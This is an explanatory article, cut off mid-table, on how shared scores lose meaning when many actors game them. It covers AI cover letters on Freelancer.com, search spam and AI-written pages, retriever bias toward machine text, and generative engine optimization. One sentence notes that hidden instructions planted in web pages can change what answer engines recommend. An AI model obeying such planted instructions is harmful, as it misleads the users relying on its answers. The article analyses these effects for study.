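# Collective gaming of shared rankings and engagement metrics by AI agents

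## How a shared score loses its meaning when everyone optimizes it

Search ranks, star ratings, play counts and leaderboard positions are proxies for things that are hard to observe, such as the relevance of a web page or the quality of a product. Better scores bring money and attention, so people and companies work to raise them, and AI systems increasingly do that work. When many competitors raise the same score at once, their gains can cancel out, and the score can lose the connection with quality that made it useful.

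One example comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short remote jobs, where workers bid with a price and a cover letter. On April 19, 2023, the company gave workers on its higher membership plans a button that writes a letter fitted to the job post. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measures how closely more than 5 million letters, from three months before the launch to five months after it, matched the wording of their job posts. Before the launch, a match one standard deviation closer was associated with a 17% higher chance of winning the job. Afterwards, the link between a close match and a callback (the employer opening a private chat with the bidder) weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared.

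The button produced only about 17% of the letters, but tailoring lost value in the others too. It counted for 36% less in those and 70% less in letters from the button. Employers could not see who had used the button, though the bigger drop for its letters suggests that they sometimes guessed. Some of the other letters may also have come from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. Workers with access to the button seem to have gained about 5% more callbacks, but Cui and colleagues do not regard that estimate as robust.

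These findings measure how much employers relied on the letters. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined whether the letters had become less informative, using data on coding jobs from the same site. Tailored applications used to predict that a worker, once hired, would complete the job, but they no longer did after large language models (the text-generating systems behind tools such as ChatGPT) became common. In the paper's simulation of a market where written applications carry no information, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. In the actual market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages after the button appeared.

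These employers used tailoring as a *shared proxy*, a score that stands in for a hard-to-observe quality and that many actors try to raise at the same time. Nobody on the site published tailoring as a number, but employers rewarded it like one. *Gaming* is effort that raises the score without raising the quality by as much, and *collective gaming* is gaming by many actors at once, whether or not they coordinate. The result on Freelancer.com was *signal loss*, a fall in how much users can learn about the quality from the score. Many scores are also *positional metrics*, such as rank or market share, which matter only relative to others' scores, so one actor's gain is another's loss. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no actor can gain by changing strategy alone, and it can be an outcome that nobody likes.

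### Goodhart's law with more than one optimizer

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy in 1975 that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. An online post that extends their work, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, illustrates three of them with height and skill at basketball.

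In the *regressional* variant, choosing the highest scorers also chooses the largest errors in the score, so a random seven-footer will probably play basketball worse than his height suggests. In the *extremal* variant, very high scores occur under conditions where the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. The tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In the *causal* variant, someone acts on one of two correlated things and wrongly expects the other to follow, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. In the *adversarial* variant, other people with their own goals respond to the score and break its link with the original goal, as a recruit would by putting lifts in his shoes.

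Gaming belongs mostly to the adversarial variant, which requires only one recruit and one coach, but having many optimizers creates further problems. The online post tentatively lists five, without formal models, and two apply directly to shared scores. "Accidental steering" occurs when actors whose individual influence is harmless together push a system into a state where the score stops working. "Coordination failure" occurs when actors clash despite having compatible goals, and they may be unable to escape the bad outcome even when they all want to.

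Selection adds further pressure. If high scorers survive and others copy them, practices that favor the score will spread, even among people who never set out to game it. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) simulates competitors who care about a shared social goal as well as about winning. Selection alone would drive them to practices that serve only the score. Their concern for the goal limits this drift, but competition still undermines their ability to pursue it, which Braganza calls lock-in. One proposed example is the journal impact factor, which persists although many scientists dislike it. The simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent, but measuring how often it operates in real institutions would take empirical evidence.

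### Ten websites and one prize

A calculation with invented numbers shows why restraint is hard. Ten equally good websites compete for search engine visitors worth 100 in total. Each site's share of the 100 is proportional to its weight in the ranking. All ten start with a weight of 1, so each earns 10. Any site can pay 5 to game the ranking, which triples its weight and does nothing for its readers.

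If only one site games the score, it has a weight of 3 out of a total of 12. It collects 25, pays 5 for the gaming and nets 20, twice what it earned before. The other nine sites each drop from 10 to 8.3. If all ten sites game the score, each has a weight of 3 out of 30, collects 10 as it did at the start, and nets 5. A site that then stops gaming saves the 5, but its weight falls to 1 out of 28 and it collects only 3.6, less than the 5 it netted by gaming.

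| Sites that game | Each gaming site nets | Each abstaining site gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5 | – |

If none of its rivals game the score, a site earns 10 by not gaming and 20 by gaming. If all nine rivals game it, the site earns 3.6 by not gaming and 5 by gaming. A site earns more by gaming however many rivals do so, so the only equilibrium is for every site to game, which leaves each with half its original income.

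The middle of the table helps in interpreting evidence from real markets because it shows how the benefit of gaming depends on the *adoption rate*, the share of competitors who use a given optimization method. The gaming sites earn more than their original 10 when the adoption rate is below one half, and less when it is above. An experiment in which only one site used the method would correctly find that it doubles income, but that result would poorly predict what happens once the other nine sites use it too.

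If gaming the ranking cost more than 15, no site would start. Between about 6.4 and 15, some would, and below 6.4, all would. A new tool that cut the cost from 20 to 5 would therefore take this market from no gaming to universal gaming, even if the people running the sites were as honest as before. The calculation assumes a fixed prize. If the effort also made the pages more useful and so drew more visitors, the gains would not cancel completely.

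### Wasted effort and lost information

Nothing in the example misleads the visitors, because every weight triples and the shares stay the same. If the sites had differed in quality and the better ones had ranked higher, the same tripling would have kept them in the right order. The only harm is waste, since the sites spend 50 of the 100 they compete for without changing their shares.

Visitors lose out when some sites are better at gaming than others. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this by giving every actor two traits. One is the "natural action", the score that the actor would have without any incentive to raise it, which in web search corresponds to the real relevance of a page. The other is gaming ability, meaning how cheaply or willingly the actor raises the score when there is a reward for doing so. An observer sees only the sum,

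score = natural action + (manipulability × stakes × gaming ability),

where manipulability is how easily actors in general can move the score, and stakes are how strongly the reward depends on it.

Take the natural action as the quality of interest and write σq for its spread (its standard deviation across actors) and σg for the spread of the whole gaming term. If the two vary independently, the covariance of score and quality is σq², and the variance of the score is σq² + σg². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

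correlation of score with quality = σq / √(σq² + σg²).

When everyone games equally, as in the example of the ten websites, σg is zero and the correlation between score and quality is 1. When gaming varies as much as quality does, the correlation is 0.71. When it varies twice as much, the correlation is 0.45, and the score accounts for only a fifth of the variation in quality. The stakes multiply gaming ability, so a score can become a worse measure of quality simply because more depends on it. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model. As the incentive to score high grows, agents' actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about what they would do without that incentive.

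This result depends heavily on the assumption that an actor's quality is independent of its ability to raise the score. If the two have equal spreads but a correlation of 0.5, so that good actors also tend to be good at raising the score, the score correlates with quality at 0.87 instead of 0.71. If the correlation is −0.5, so that bad actors tend to be better at gaming, the figure is 0.5. In the limiting case, where each further increase in the score always takes less effort for better actors, manipulation need not destroy any information, since how far an actor climbs shows how good it is. Economists call this signaling, after the work of Michael Spence. Galdin and Silbert argue that cover letters used to work roughly this way, because tailoring a letter took effort, but less for able workers.

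The *metric owner*, the platform or organization that computes the score and can change its rules, will usually notice that the score has become less reliable and give it less weight. Actors then adjust to the new rule, and the owner adjusts again. In an example from Frankel and Kartik, a decision-maker who starts by giving the score a weight of 1 settles at 0.7, where the weight fits the behavior it provokes, though they recommend an even lower weight. Computer scientists study this loop under two names. *Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules when people change their own data to get a better decision. *Performative prediction* covers predictions that change the outcomes they describe once people act on them. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) applies both ideas to participants who train a model together and may try to improve its evaluation metric instead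 of its quality.

These two harms can lead to others. Honest actors may leave. The abstaining website's earnings fall from 10 to 3.6, and a real business might close at that point. Distrust can spread to people who did nothing wrong, as it did to freelancers who wrote their own letters. It can also hurt newcomers. Employers on Freelancer.com turned to workers' reputation scores, whose link with callbacks grew by 22%, and new workers have no reputation yet. Competitors who chase one score may all make the same thing. Where the score decides who gets the sale, buyers can pay higher prices.

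### Who does the optimizing, and what AI changes

"AI agent" is a loose term. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used products. To be included, a system had to carry out most of a task without continuous human input, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into steps, act on its surroundings through software tools instead of only conversing, and handle new or vaguely specified tasks.

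AI agents can compete for a score on their own. The Freelancer.com workers were people who used an AI tool but decided for themselves which jobs to bid on and what to send. AI developers are companies that compete by entering their models on public leaderboards. A finding about people with a writing tool may not hold for software that runs unattended.

A score that nobody has gamed can still be uninformative, and it is easy to mistake for a gamed one. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) examines 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days from Moltbook, a social network on which every member is an AI agent. Upvotes were almost unrelated to the content features measured (the correlation with a post's length was 0.06), and 97% of comments received none. The paper traces this to the checklist that agents download from the platform and carry out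 every 30 minutes, which included commenting but not upvoting.

AI first reduces the effort needed to take part. Before language models, employers in Galdin and Silbert's data valued one standard deviation more tailoring in an application as much as a $26 lower bid, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was worth that much because it took time, but among applications written with the site's AI tool, those that workers spent more time on were, if anything, less tailored. The tool also helped most where letters had been most generic, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on. In the ten-website market, if each site spent 0.5 on gaming instead of 5, all ten would still do it, but the total waste would fall from 50 to 5, and most of the remaining damage would come from lost information.

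AI also shortens the time it takes for a strategy to spread. When Moltbook redesigned its checklist in March 2026, the number of daily posts halved. Agents there reread their instructions every half hour, which no population of human users does. The episode is evidence of how fast agents follow a new instruction, but not of how fast they would discover a way to game a score. The people judging the competitors can also adapt quickly. Employers on Freelancer.com had begun to discount tailored letters within a month of the launch.

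The third change is that competitors may all think alike. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined run on just three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers disagree about how similar different models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported an average similarity in meaning of 71 to 82% between different models' answers to the same open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to one request will resemble each other. Of the pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% passed the earlier study's similarity threshold of 0.8. That does not explain all the similarity, since the earlier study's pairs passed two to three times as often, and when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers involved a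 river. They conclude that the strong claim remains unproven, partly because nobody has collected human answers for comparison. Similar wording also doesn't establish that models use similar strategies. More relevant evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that the more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

The clearest test of similar behavior is a traffic game in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Fifty copies of one GPT model chose repeatedly between two identical roads. Trips take 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly and close to 100 if they all pick the same road. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the researchers added one sentence warning that many drivers would see the same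 tip and switch, about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it, and the average rose to 95 minutes. The agents stayed there for 100 rounds even though this was not an equilibrium, since any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

The effect has limits. Claude and Gemini models shifted in the same direction but did not get fully stuck on one road, and neither did the GPT model when the researchers turned on its reasoning mode. Six groups of human players stayed near an even split under the same tip and warning, as did six more groups that saw only the previous day's travel times. In groups that mixed 15 agents with 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes, compared with the agents' 80. Choosing differently from the others helps on the roads because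 a choice is worth more when fewer others make it, whereas a website among the ten loses if it declines to do what the others do.

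## Web search and mass-produced pages

A search engine cannot observe whether a page will help the person searching, so its *ranker*, the algorithm that orders pages, relies on signals that tend to accompany helpful pages. Search engine optimization (SEO) means improving how a page does on those signals. Some SEO helps everybody, since a clear title makes a good page easier to find, and some is gaming. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of SEO. If all of that were gaming, and the market worked like that of the ten websites, adoption this high would leave even the optimizers worse off than if nobody had started.

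### Words, links and clicks

Early search engines mostly compared the words of a query with the words on a page. In the 1990s and 2000s, marketers exploited this through keyword stuffing, adding popular search terms to their pages, sometimes hidden from view. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) recounts that some marketers showed Google's page-collecting software a version full of keywords and showed human visitors a different one.

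Google began ranking pages by links as well as words. Its PageRank formula scores a page by the number and importance of the pages that link to it, and the score amounts to the share of time that someone following links at random would spend there. Links were harder to fake than words because they had to come from other people's sites, but site owners soon bought them, traded them and planted them in forum comments, all of which Google now lists as link spam. Others bought expired domain names to exploit the reputation that the previous owner had earned. Links are still sold today. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes 32 near-identical websites of mostly machine-written text that carry no advertising and seem to exist to link to members of a Russian network that sites pay to raise their rankings.

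Search companies also record which results people click. A click shows only that a result looked promising, so a page with an enticing title can get as many clicks as a useful page. Software can also fake clicks.

### The economics of an affiliate page

Much of the gaming in product search makes money through affiliate links. A page recommends a pair of headphones and links to a shop, which pays the page's owner a commission when a reader clicks or buys. Readers have to trust the recommendation, but they can do so without knowing the site. Bevendorff and colleagues point out that people who trust their search engine also trust the pages it ranks highly. The owner may therefore earn more by improving the page's rank than by improving the review.

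Language models make it worthwhile to publish pages that earn very little. Suppose a page on the best anvils earns $3 a month. If a writer charges $200 for it, the page takes five and a half years to pay for itself. If a language model writes it for ten cents, it pays for itself in a day. These numbers are invented, but *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search marketing agency Graphite, also puts the cost of a human-written article at hundreds of dollars.

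He and Govindan found 18 websites that share one advertising account and together hold more than 290,000 posts. Each site covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. At $200 per post, human writers would have charged about $58 million. Owners of mostly machine-written sites also seem to care less about whether readers come back, since 3.1% of these sites asked for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites.

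### A year of product searches

By 2022 many people were complaining that search results had become worse, but their evidence was anecdotal. Bevendorff and colleagues, computer scientists in Leipzig and Weimar, set out to test the claim. They took product categories from two public lists, dropped those unsuited to product reviews, such as live animals and airplanes, and turned the rest into 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones". They ran every search on Bing, on DuckDuckGo and on Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results, and saved the top 20 pages. They did this first in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. DuckDuckGo's results were so similar to Bing's that the study in effect covers two search engines.

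As a baseline, the researchers ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that covers 200 million popular web pages. ChatNoir ranks pages with BM25, a formula that gives a page a higher score for containing the words of the query, especially rare ones, and ignores links and clicks. Its collection includes many pages that people optimized for Google, but hardly anyone optimizes for ChatNoir.

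Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of the results from Google, 42% from Bing and 18% from ChatNoir, but only 2.35% of the collection that ChatNoir searches. Part of the difference could arise because Google was better at detecting that the searcher wanted reviews, as 54% of its results were reviews, compared with 39% of ChatNoir's. This cannot fully explain the difference, because only a small portion of product reviews on the web use affiliate links.

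The researchers used several simple measures to judge the writing. The *type-token ratio* divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words, so repetitive texts score low. They also calculated the share of function words, such as "the" and "of", and a standard readability score. On average, higher-ranked pages were longer, more repetitive and easier to read, and they carried more affiliate links. Reviews with affiliate links had the most repetitive vocabulary.

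Some of these correlations with rank reach 0.99, but they overstate how closely the measures track rank for individual pages. Each correlation compares 20 averages, one for every position, and averaging removes nearly all the variation among pages. The same measures could not predict where any single page would rank. The type-token ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because words repeat, so the long pages near the top would score lower on it even if they were just as well written.

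The researchers also sorted by hand the sites that appeared most often. Of 45 such sites in Google's results, they classed one as an authentic review site that tests products, seven as review farms that produce low-effort recommendations, and four as spam. Of 62 in Bing's results, they classed 14 as spam. These labels involve judgment, and the two people who independently assigned them agreed on about three quarters of the sites.

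Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking system during the study. Spam sites often vanished after an update, and the pages with the most affiliate links came to have fewer. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly regained ground. The researchers concluded that search engines were most likely in a constant struggle with spam, rather than losing to it or beating it.

Google's results improved somewhat during the study, though headlines about it left this out. They contained less affiliate spam at the end than at the start, and in the last two rounds Google had begun to rank some affiliate pages lower. Bing started out worse but improved more. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70%, though it remained high. However, the type-token ratio kept falling on all the search engines, so there was no sign that the writing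 had become richer.

### AI-written pages on the web and in top results

The study ended ten months after the release of ChatGPT, before most of the growth in machine-written pages. Later research has measured the share of AI-written pages both on the web as a whole and near the top of search results.

Outsiders cannot sample Google's index, so studies of the whole web mostly use Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) drew 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots and corrected for the known errors of AI detectors. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran one detector over almost half a million English pages for the Pew Research Center. Graphite looked only at articles and sorted them by publication date, and He and Govindan classified whole websites,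 using 15 pages from each.

In *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content*, Law (2026) collected the first ten results of 100,000 Google searches and could test about 150,000 of the pages. Law works for Ahrefs, which sells SEO software. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers articles on the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms.

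| What the researchers counted | When | AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On the web** | | | |
| Pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text, all languages | August 2026 | about 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English pages with significant signs of AI authorship | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Newly published English articles, mostly AI-written | early 2026 | 50% | Graphite |
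| Newly archived English websites, mostly AI-written | January–July 2026 | at least 20.9% | He and Govindan |
| **In top results** | | | |
| Google's top ten, pages at least 80% AI-written | June 2026 | 8.4% (position 1) to 11.7% (position 10) | Law |
| Google's first two pages, articles mostly AI-written | June 2025 | 14% | Graphite |
| Bing's top 20 for how-to searches, websites mostly AI-written | 2025 | at least 13.6% | He and Govindan |

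The share of web pages written by AI is less certain than any single study suggests. Visokay and colleagues report a margin of error of less than one percentage point. Yet their estimate for English-only pages is 33%, three times Pew's figure, even though they used the same archive and partly the same detector. They excluded pages with very little text and corrected for AI-written pages that the detectors missed, whereas Bestvater and colleagues at Pew reported what one detector flagged. It is unclear whether these choices explain the whole gap. Pew also found signs of AI in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release, but it says only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date that allows such a check.

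Both studies show a steep rise. Visokay and colleagues estimate a rise of 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and 8.1 points a year since. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near one half since early 2025. New articles at that rate keep raising the overall share, but the acceleration must have another cause, such as a greater volume of new pages, rewritten old pages or kinds of page that Graphite excluded.

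Most of the growth in AI text is on sites that few others link to. In August 2026, 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most connected. A ranker that still counts links would place many of these pages low in the results without examining their text.

That may be one reason heavily AI-written pages are fairly scarce in Google's top results. In a separate sample, Law also found that Google had indexed 40% of the most heavily AI-written pages, compared with 49% of those with the least AI text, and that pages with less AI text appeared in results two to three times as often. Law acknowledges that the sites that publish AI text may simply be newer or less known.

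Graphite's figures, 50% of new articles and 14% of ranked ones, don't prove that Google removes most machine-written text. Ranked articles include many from before ChatGPT, so their AI share would be lower even if Google treated human-written and machine-written articles alike. In a better test, which compared one randomly chosen page of each kind for search terms where both appeared, the human-written page tended to rank higher.

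Bing seems to distinguish less between machine-written sites and others. In He and Govindan's data, sites with mostly machine-written text had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites. Nearly two thirds of the how-to searches returned at least one machine-written site in the first 20 results.

### Retrieval models and machine-written text

Besides matching words, search engines now use *dense retrievers*, neural networks that turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and rank the passages by how well their numbers match the query's. Several earlier studies found that these models rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. If rankers generally did this, publishers would have a reason to switch to AI writing even where readers gained nothing.

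Neural retrievers' preference for machine-written text appears to come from training. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that pair human passages with machine-written counterparts. The five models trained on large sets of passages labeled as relevant favored the machine-written version in all 70 combinations of model and collection, and the preference was statistically significant in 61. Models without such training had no consistent preference.

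The researchers then trained three of these neutral models on MS MARCO, a standard set of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. On most collections, this shifted the models' preference toward machine text. The score of one model, Contriever, fell from +0.280 to +0.012 on a scale where +1 means that only human passages reach the top five and −1 means that only machine passages do. Xion and Nejdl (2026) found in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* that the same training reversed Contriever's preference from human to machine text on two other collections.

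It is less clear why training has this effect. Huang and colleagues observed that passages marked as relevant, like machine-written ones, tend to be more fluent and use more specific vocabulary than the rest, so a retriever may learn the style along with the relevance. But fluency, measured by how well a language model predicts the text, had a tiny correlation with the retrievers' scores, at most 0.033 in either direction, and Xion and Nejdl found that predictability matched relevance hardly better than chance. Search companies can reduce the bias without knowing its exact cause. Choosing training examples with more even styles reduced it, as did removing the part that reflects style from the numbers that represent a passage.

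These experiments did not test a commercial search engine, which also uses links, clicks and spam filters. AI-written pages rank somewhat lower on Google, so other factors must outweigh any preference for AI-written text in its ranking.

### Recognizing a machine-written page

A company can't demote text for being AI-written unless it can recognize it, and detectors become outdated quickly. A method that He and Govindan built on a free detector missed only about 2% of the machine-written sites they generated in 2025, but it caught none of the 67 they made with an updated website builder in September 2026. A commercial detector caught all 67 but cost more than 300 times as much. Software that rewords text can also defeat many detectors.

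In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) looked for traces of AI writing in how a text is organized. Madler, whose company sells optimization for AI answers, collected 2,250 blog posts that 268 companies had published before ChatGPT. A language model summarized each post as a brief, and five models (versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi) each wrote a post from every brief, for a total of 11,250 new posts. Another model then answered 203 questions about every post, 176 on structure and 27 on style.

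The typical machine-written post states its thesis and outlines its plan before the first section, contrasts a modern approach with an outdated one, and ends by restating the thesis. Human posts are more often short and more often mention specific dates. A classifier that used only questions about structure had a macro-F1 score of 97.0 out of 100 on posts from companies absent from its training data. Macro-F1 gives human and AI posts equal weight, even though there were five times as many AI posts. The score was still 96.1 after each model had reworded its own posts.

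That score is high, but it would not be enough for automatic penalties. The classifier mislabeled 29 of 1,740 posts, including 20 of the 290 human posts. If a quarter of all pages were machine-written and the error rates stayed the same, about one in six of the pages it flagged would be human work. The rewording was also a mild test, since a classifier that used only the style questions lost just one point too. All the AI posts were first drafts without human editing, and conventional detectors scored a perfect 100 on them before the rewording.

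SlopShape also shows how similar machine-written posts are to one another. Humans wrote 146 of the posts with the most unusual structures, and AI wrote 2. The experiment had no ranking to compete for, so the similarity came from how the models write by default, not from gaming. Publishers who adopt these models could end up with similar pages without copying one another.

### A rule about purpose

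Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a policy against "scaled content abuse", along with rules on expired domains and on outside content placed on a respected site to benefit from its reputation. Google has since widened the policy to cover manipulation of its AI answers. The current version defines the abuse as generating many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users", and it applies to such content "no matter how it's created". Examples include AI-written pages that add nothing for users, text stitched together from other sites, and networks of websites that hide how much one owner is producing. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or not appear in results at all.

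A rule against AI authorship would penalize useful pages. In its guidance for site owners, Google describes generative AI as helpful for research and for structuring original content. The rule would also spare content farms that employ people, and review farms and spam already filled the results in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. Enforcement would depend on detectors that the next model might defeat. The present rule has a weakness too, because purpose is no easier to observe than quality, so Google has to infer it from things that publishers can disguise.

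There is little evidence of the rule's effect. Practical Ecommerce's *Google Spam Policies, Explained* reported that Google had also penalized many sites by hand for publishing too much AI-written or poor-quality material. *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search* summarizes an experiment that published 2,000 unedited AI articles on 20 websites with no established reputation. Google indexed 71% of them within 36 days, but by the third month only 3% were still among the top 100 results. The experiment had no human-written articles on similar sites for comparison, so the drop could be due to the text, the lack of links or the rule.

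Law found no similar collapse in a larger sample, where heavily AI-written pages kept roughly stable visibility between June 2025 and June 2026. But Law sampled pages that were still online, which would exclude any that their owners had taken down after losing traffic. None of this evidence separates the effect of the policy from the effects of Google's other changes to its ranker.

### Has search become worse?

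The complaint can mean that rankers have become worse at telling good pages from bad, or that people now see more bad pages. The two can move in opposite directions, as a simple relationship shows:

odds of a bad page in the results = odds of a bad page among the candidates × (chance that the ranker shows a bad page ÷ chance that it shows a good one).

Suppose bad pages rise from 10% to 25% of the candidates for a search. The ratio of bad pages to good ones triples, from 1:9 to 1:3, so the ranker must become three times as selective to keep the results as good as they were. If it becomes only twice as selective, the results get worse even though spam filtering has improved.

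There is good evidence that rankers are useful. In the product searches, Google found more reviews than the word-matching baseline did, and affiliate spam in its results declined over the year. By 2026, heavily AI-written pages made up only about a tenth of its top ten results. However, the vocabulary of product pages became more repetitive, affiliate pages recovered between updates, and Bing ranked machine-written sites almost as high as others.

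These measurements do not establish a general decline in search quality. Bevendorff and colleagues chose product-review searches because they expected them to be especially vulnerable, and their measures of vocabulary and links do not show whether people found what they needed. AI authorship is also a poor proxy for low quality, since careful and careless publishers alike can use language models or hire writers. The product-search data begin in August 2022, so they cannot show whether people who remember better results from ten years earlier are right.

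## AI answer engines and competition to be cited

An answer engine replies to a question in prose and cites the web pages it used, instead of only listing links. Examples include ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its ordinary results). People who get what they need from the answer may never open a link, so websites now compete to be cited in it as well as to rank in search results.

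Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google in December 2025 for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. Of the 5,000 sampled from real searches, 51.5% produced an AI Overview. The rate was 95% for complex questions taken from Reddit and 17% for shopping keywords such as "star lamp projector galaxy".

### From question to citation

An answer engine either searches the web or answers from what its model learned in training. If it searches, it often splits the question into several simpler queries and retrieves candidate pages for each. A ranker orders the candidates, and the top few go into the model's *context*, the text the model reads before answering. The model then writes the answer and attaches citations to its sentences.

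A site owner can try to influence most of these steps. Ordinary SEO can help the engine find a page and rank it well. Editing the text can change how much of it the model uses once the page is in the context. *Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means editing web content so that answer engines cite it more or earlier. Owners can also seek mentions on other sites that the engine reads, such as forums. Experiments have shown that hidden instructions in a page can change what an engine recommends.

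A page has to get through every step to earn a citation. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, writes this as a product:

chance of a citation = chance that the engine searches × chance that it then retrieves the page × chance that it then cites the page.

Suppose an engine searches for half of all questions, retrieves a certain page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page half the time it retrieves it. The page then has a 2.5% chance of being cited for any given question. A rewrite that raises the citation rate after retrieval from 50% to 60% lifts that chance to 3%. But if the same rewrite also cuts retrieval from 10% to 8%, the chance falls to 2.4%, slightly below where it started. Most GEO experiments measure only the citation rate after retrieval.

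### The first GEO experiment

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the name "generative engine optimization" in *GEO* and built a simple answer engine to test the idea. For each of 1,000 test queries, they took the top five Google results and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write five answers from the text. They then chose one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and ran the engine again.

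The researchers' main measure was each page's share of the answer. To calculate it, they counted the words in every sentence that cited the page and multiplied each sentence's count by a weight that fell from about 1 at the start of the answer to 0.37 at the end. If a sentence cited several pages, they divided its words equally among them. They then scaled the results so that the five pages' shares added up to 100.

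An unedited page had an average share of 19.3. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2, adding statistics to 25.2, and citing sources to 24.6. Keyword stuffing, an old SEO technique, lowered it to 17.7. The 41% relative gain from quotations is the source of the claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez notes that people often repeat this claim as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The experiment could not support that promise because the model already had all five pages in its context and did not have to find them.

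Because the shares add up to 100, they are also a positional metric. The 7.9 points that a page gained by adding quotations came from the other four pages, whose average share fell from 20.2 to 18.2. Aggarwal and colleagues anticipated that everyone might adopt GEO, and they also tested rewriting all five pages at once. The table shows how each page's share changed, by its original Google rank.

| Rewrite applied to all five pages | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
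|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing sources | −30.3% | +2.5% | +20.4% | +15.5% | +115.1% |
| Adding quotations | −22.9% | −7.0% | +3.5% | +25.1% | +99.7% |
| Adding statistics | −20.6% | −3.9% | +8.1% | +10.0% | +97.9% |

Each percentage is relative to the page's own starting share, so a larger percentage gain than loss does not mean the pages gained overall. If the first page started with 30 points and the fifth with 8 (invented figures), the first page's 30.3% loss and the fifth's 115.1% gain would both be about 9 points.

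Aggarwal and colleagues welcomed this result because small sites often rank low for having few links, not for having worse pages. But Google's ranking also partly reflects which pages are better, and rewriting every page may have erased some of that information. They did not measure the pages' quality, so they could not tell which effect was larger.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the rewriting was gaming. A page about robots and jobs gained 65.5% after the rewrite added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade". Such a figure helps the reader if it is true, but helps only the page if the model made it up. Martinez points out that the experiment had no strong check on truth.

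### A broader test with weaker results

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested GEO on 1,921 queries and 16,360 documents in six domains. In three of them, the model receives a set of descriptions, usually ten, of Amazon goods, video games or books and recommends the best five. In the other three, it answers questions using web pages, news articles or excerpts from debates.

The researchers measured *rank gain*, the position of a page's citation before the change minus its position afterwards. A page that moves from fourth to second has a gain of 2. For each query, they averaged the gains of all the pages that adopted a method, and then they averaged over queries.

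The researchers tested nine methods. Seven came from the first GEO experiment, and "content improvement" combined those seven in a single rewrite. "LLM guidance" kept the page's original text and added a summary for the model at the top. The table gives average rank gains for the two new methods when only one page used them and GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. The last column shows the effect of moving the unedited page to the best position in the model's context.

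| Domain | Queries | Documents | LLM guidance | Content improvement | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 500 | 5,000 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 2.77 |
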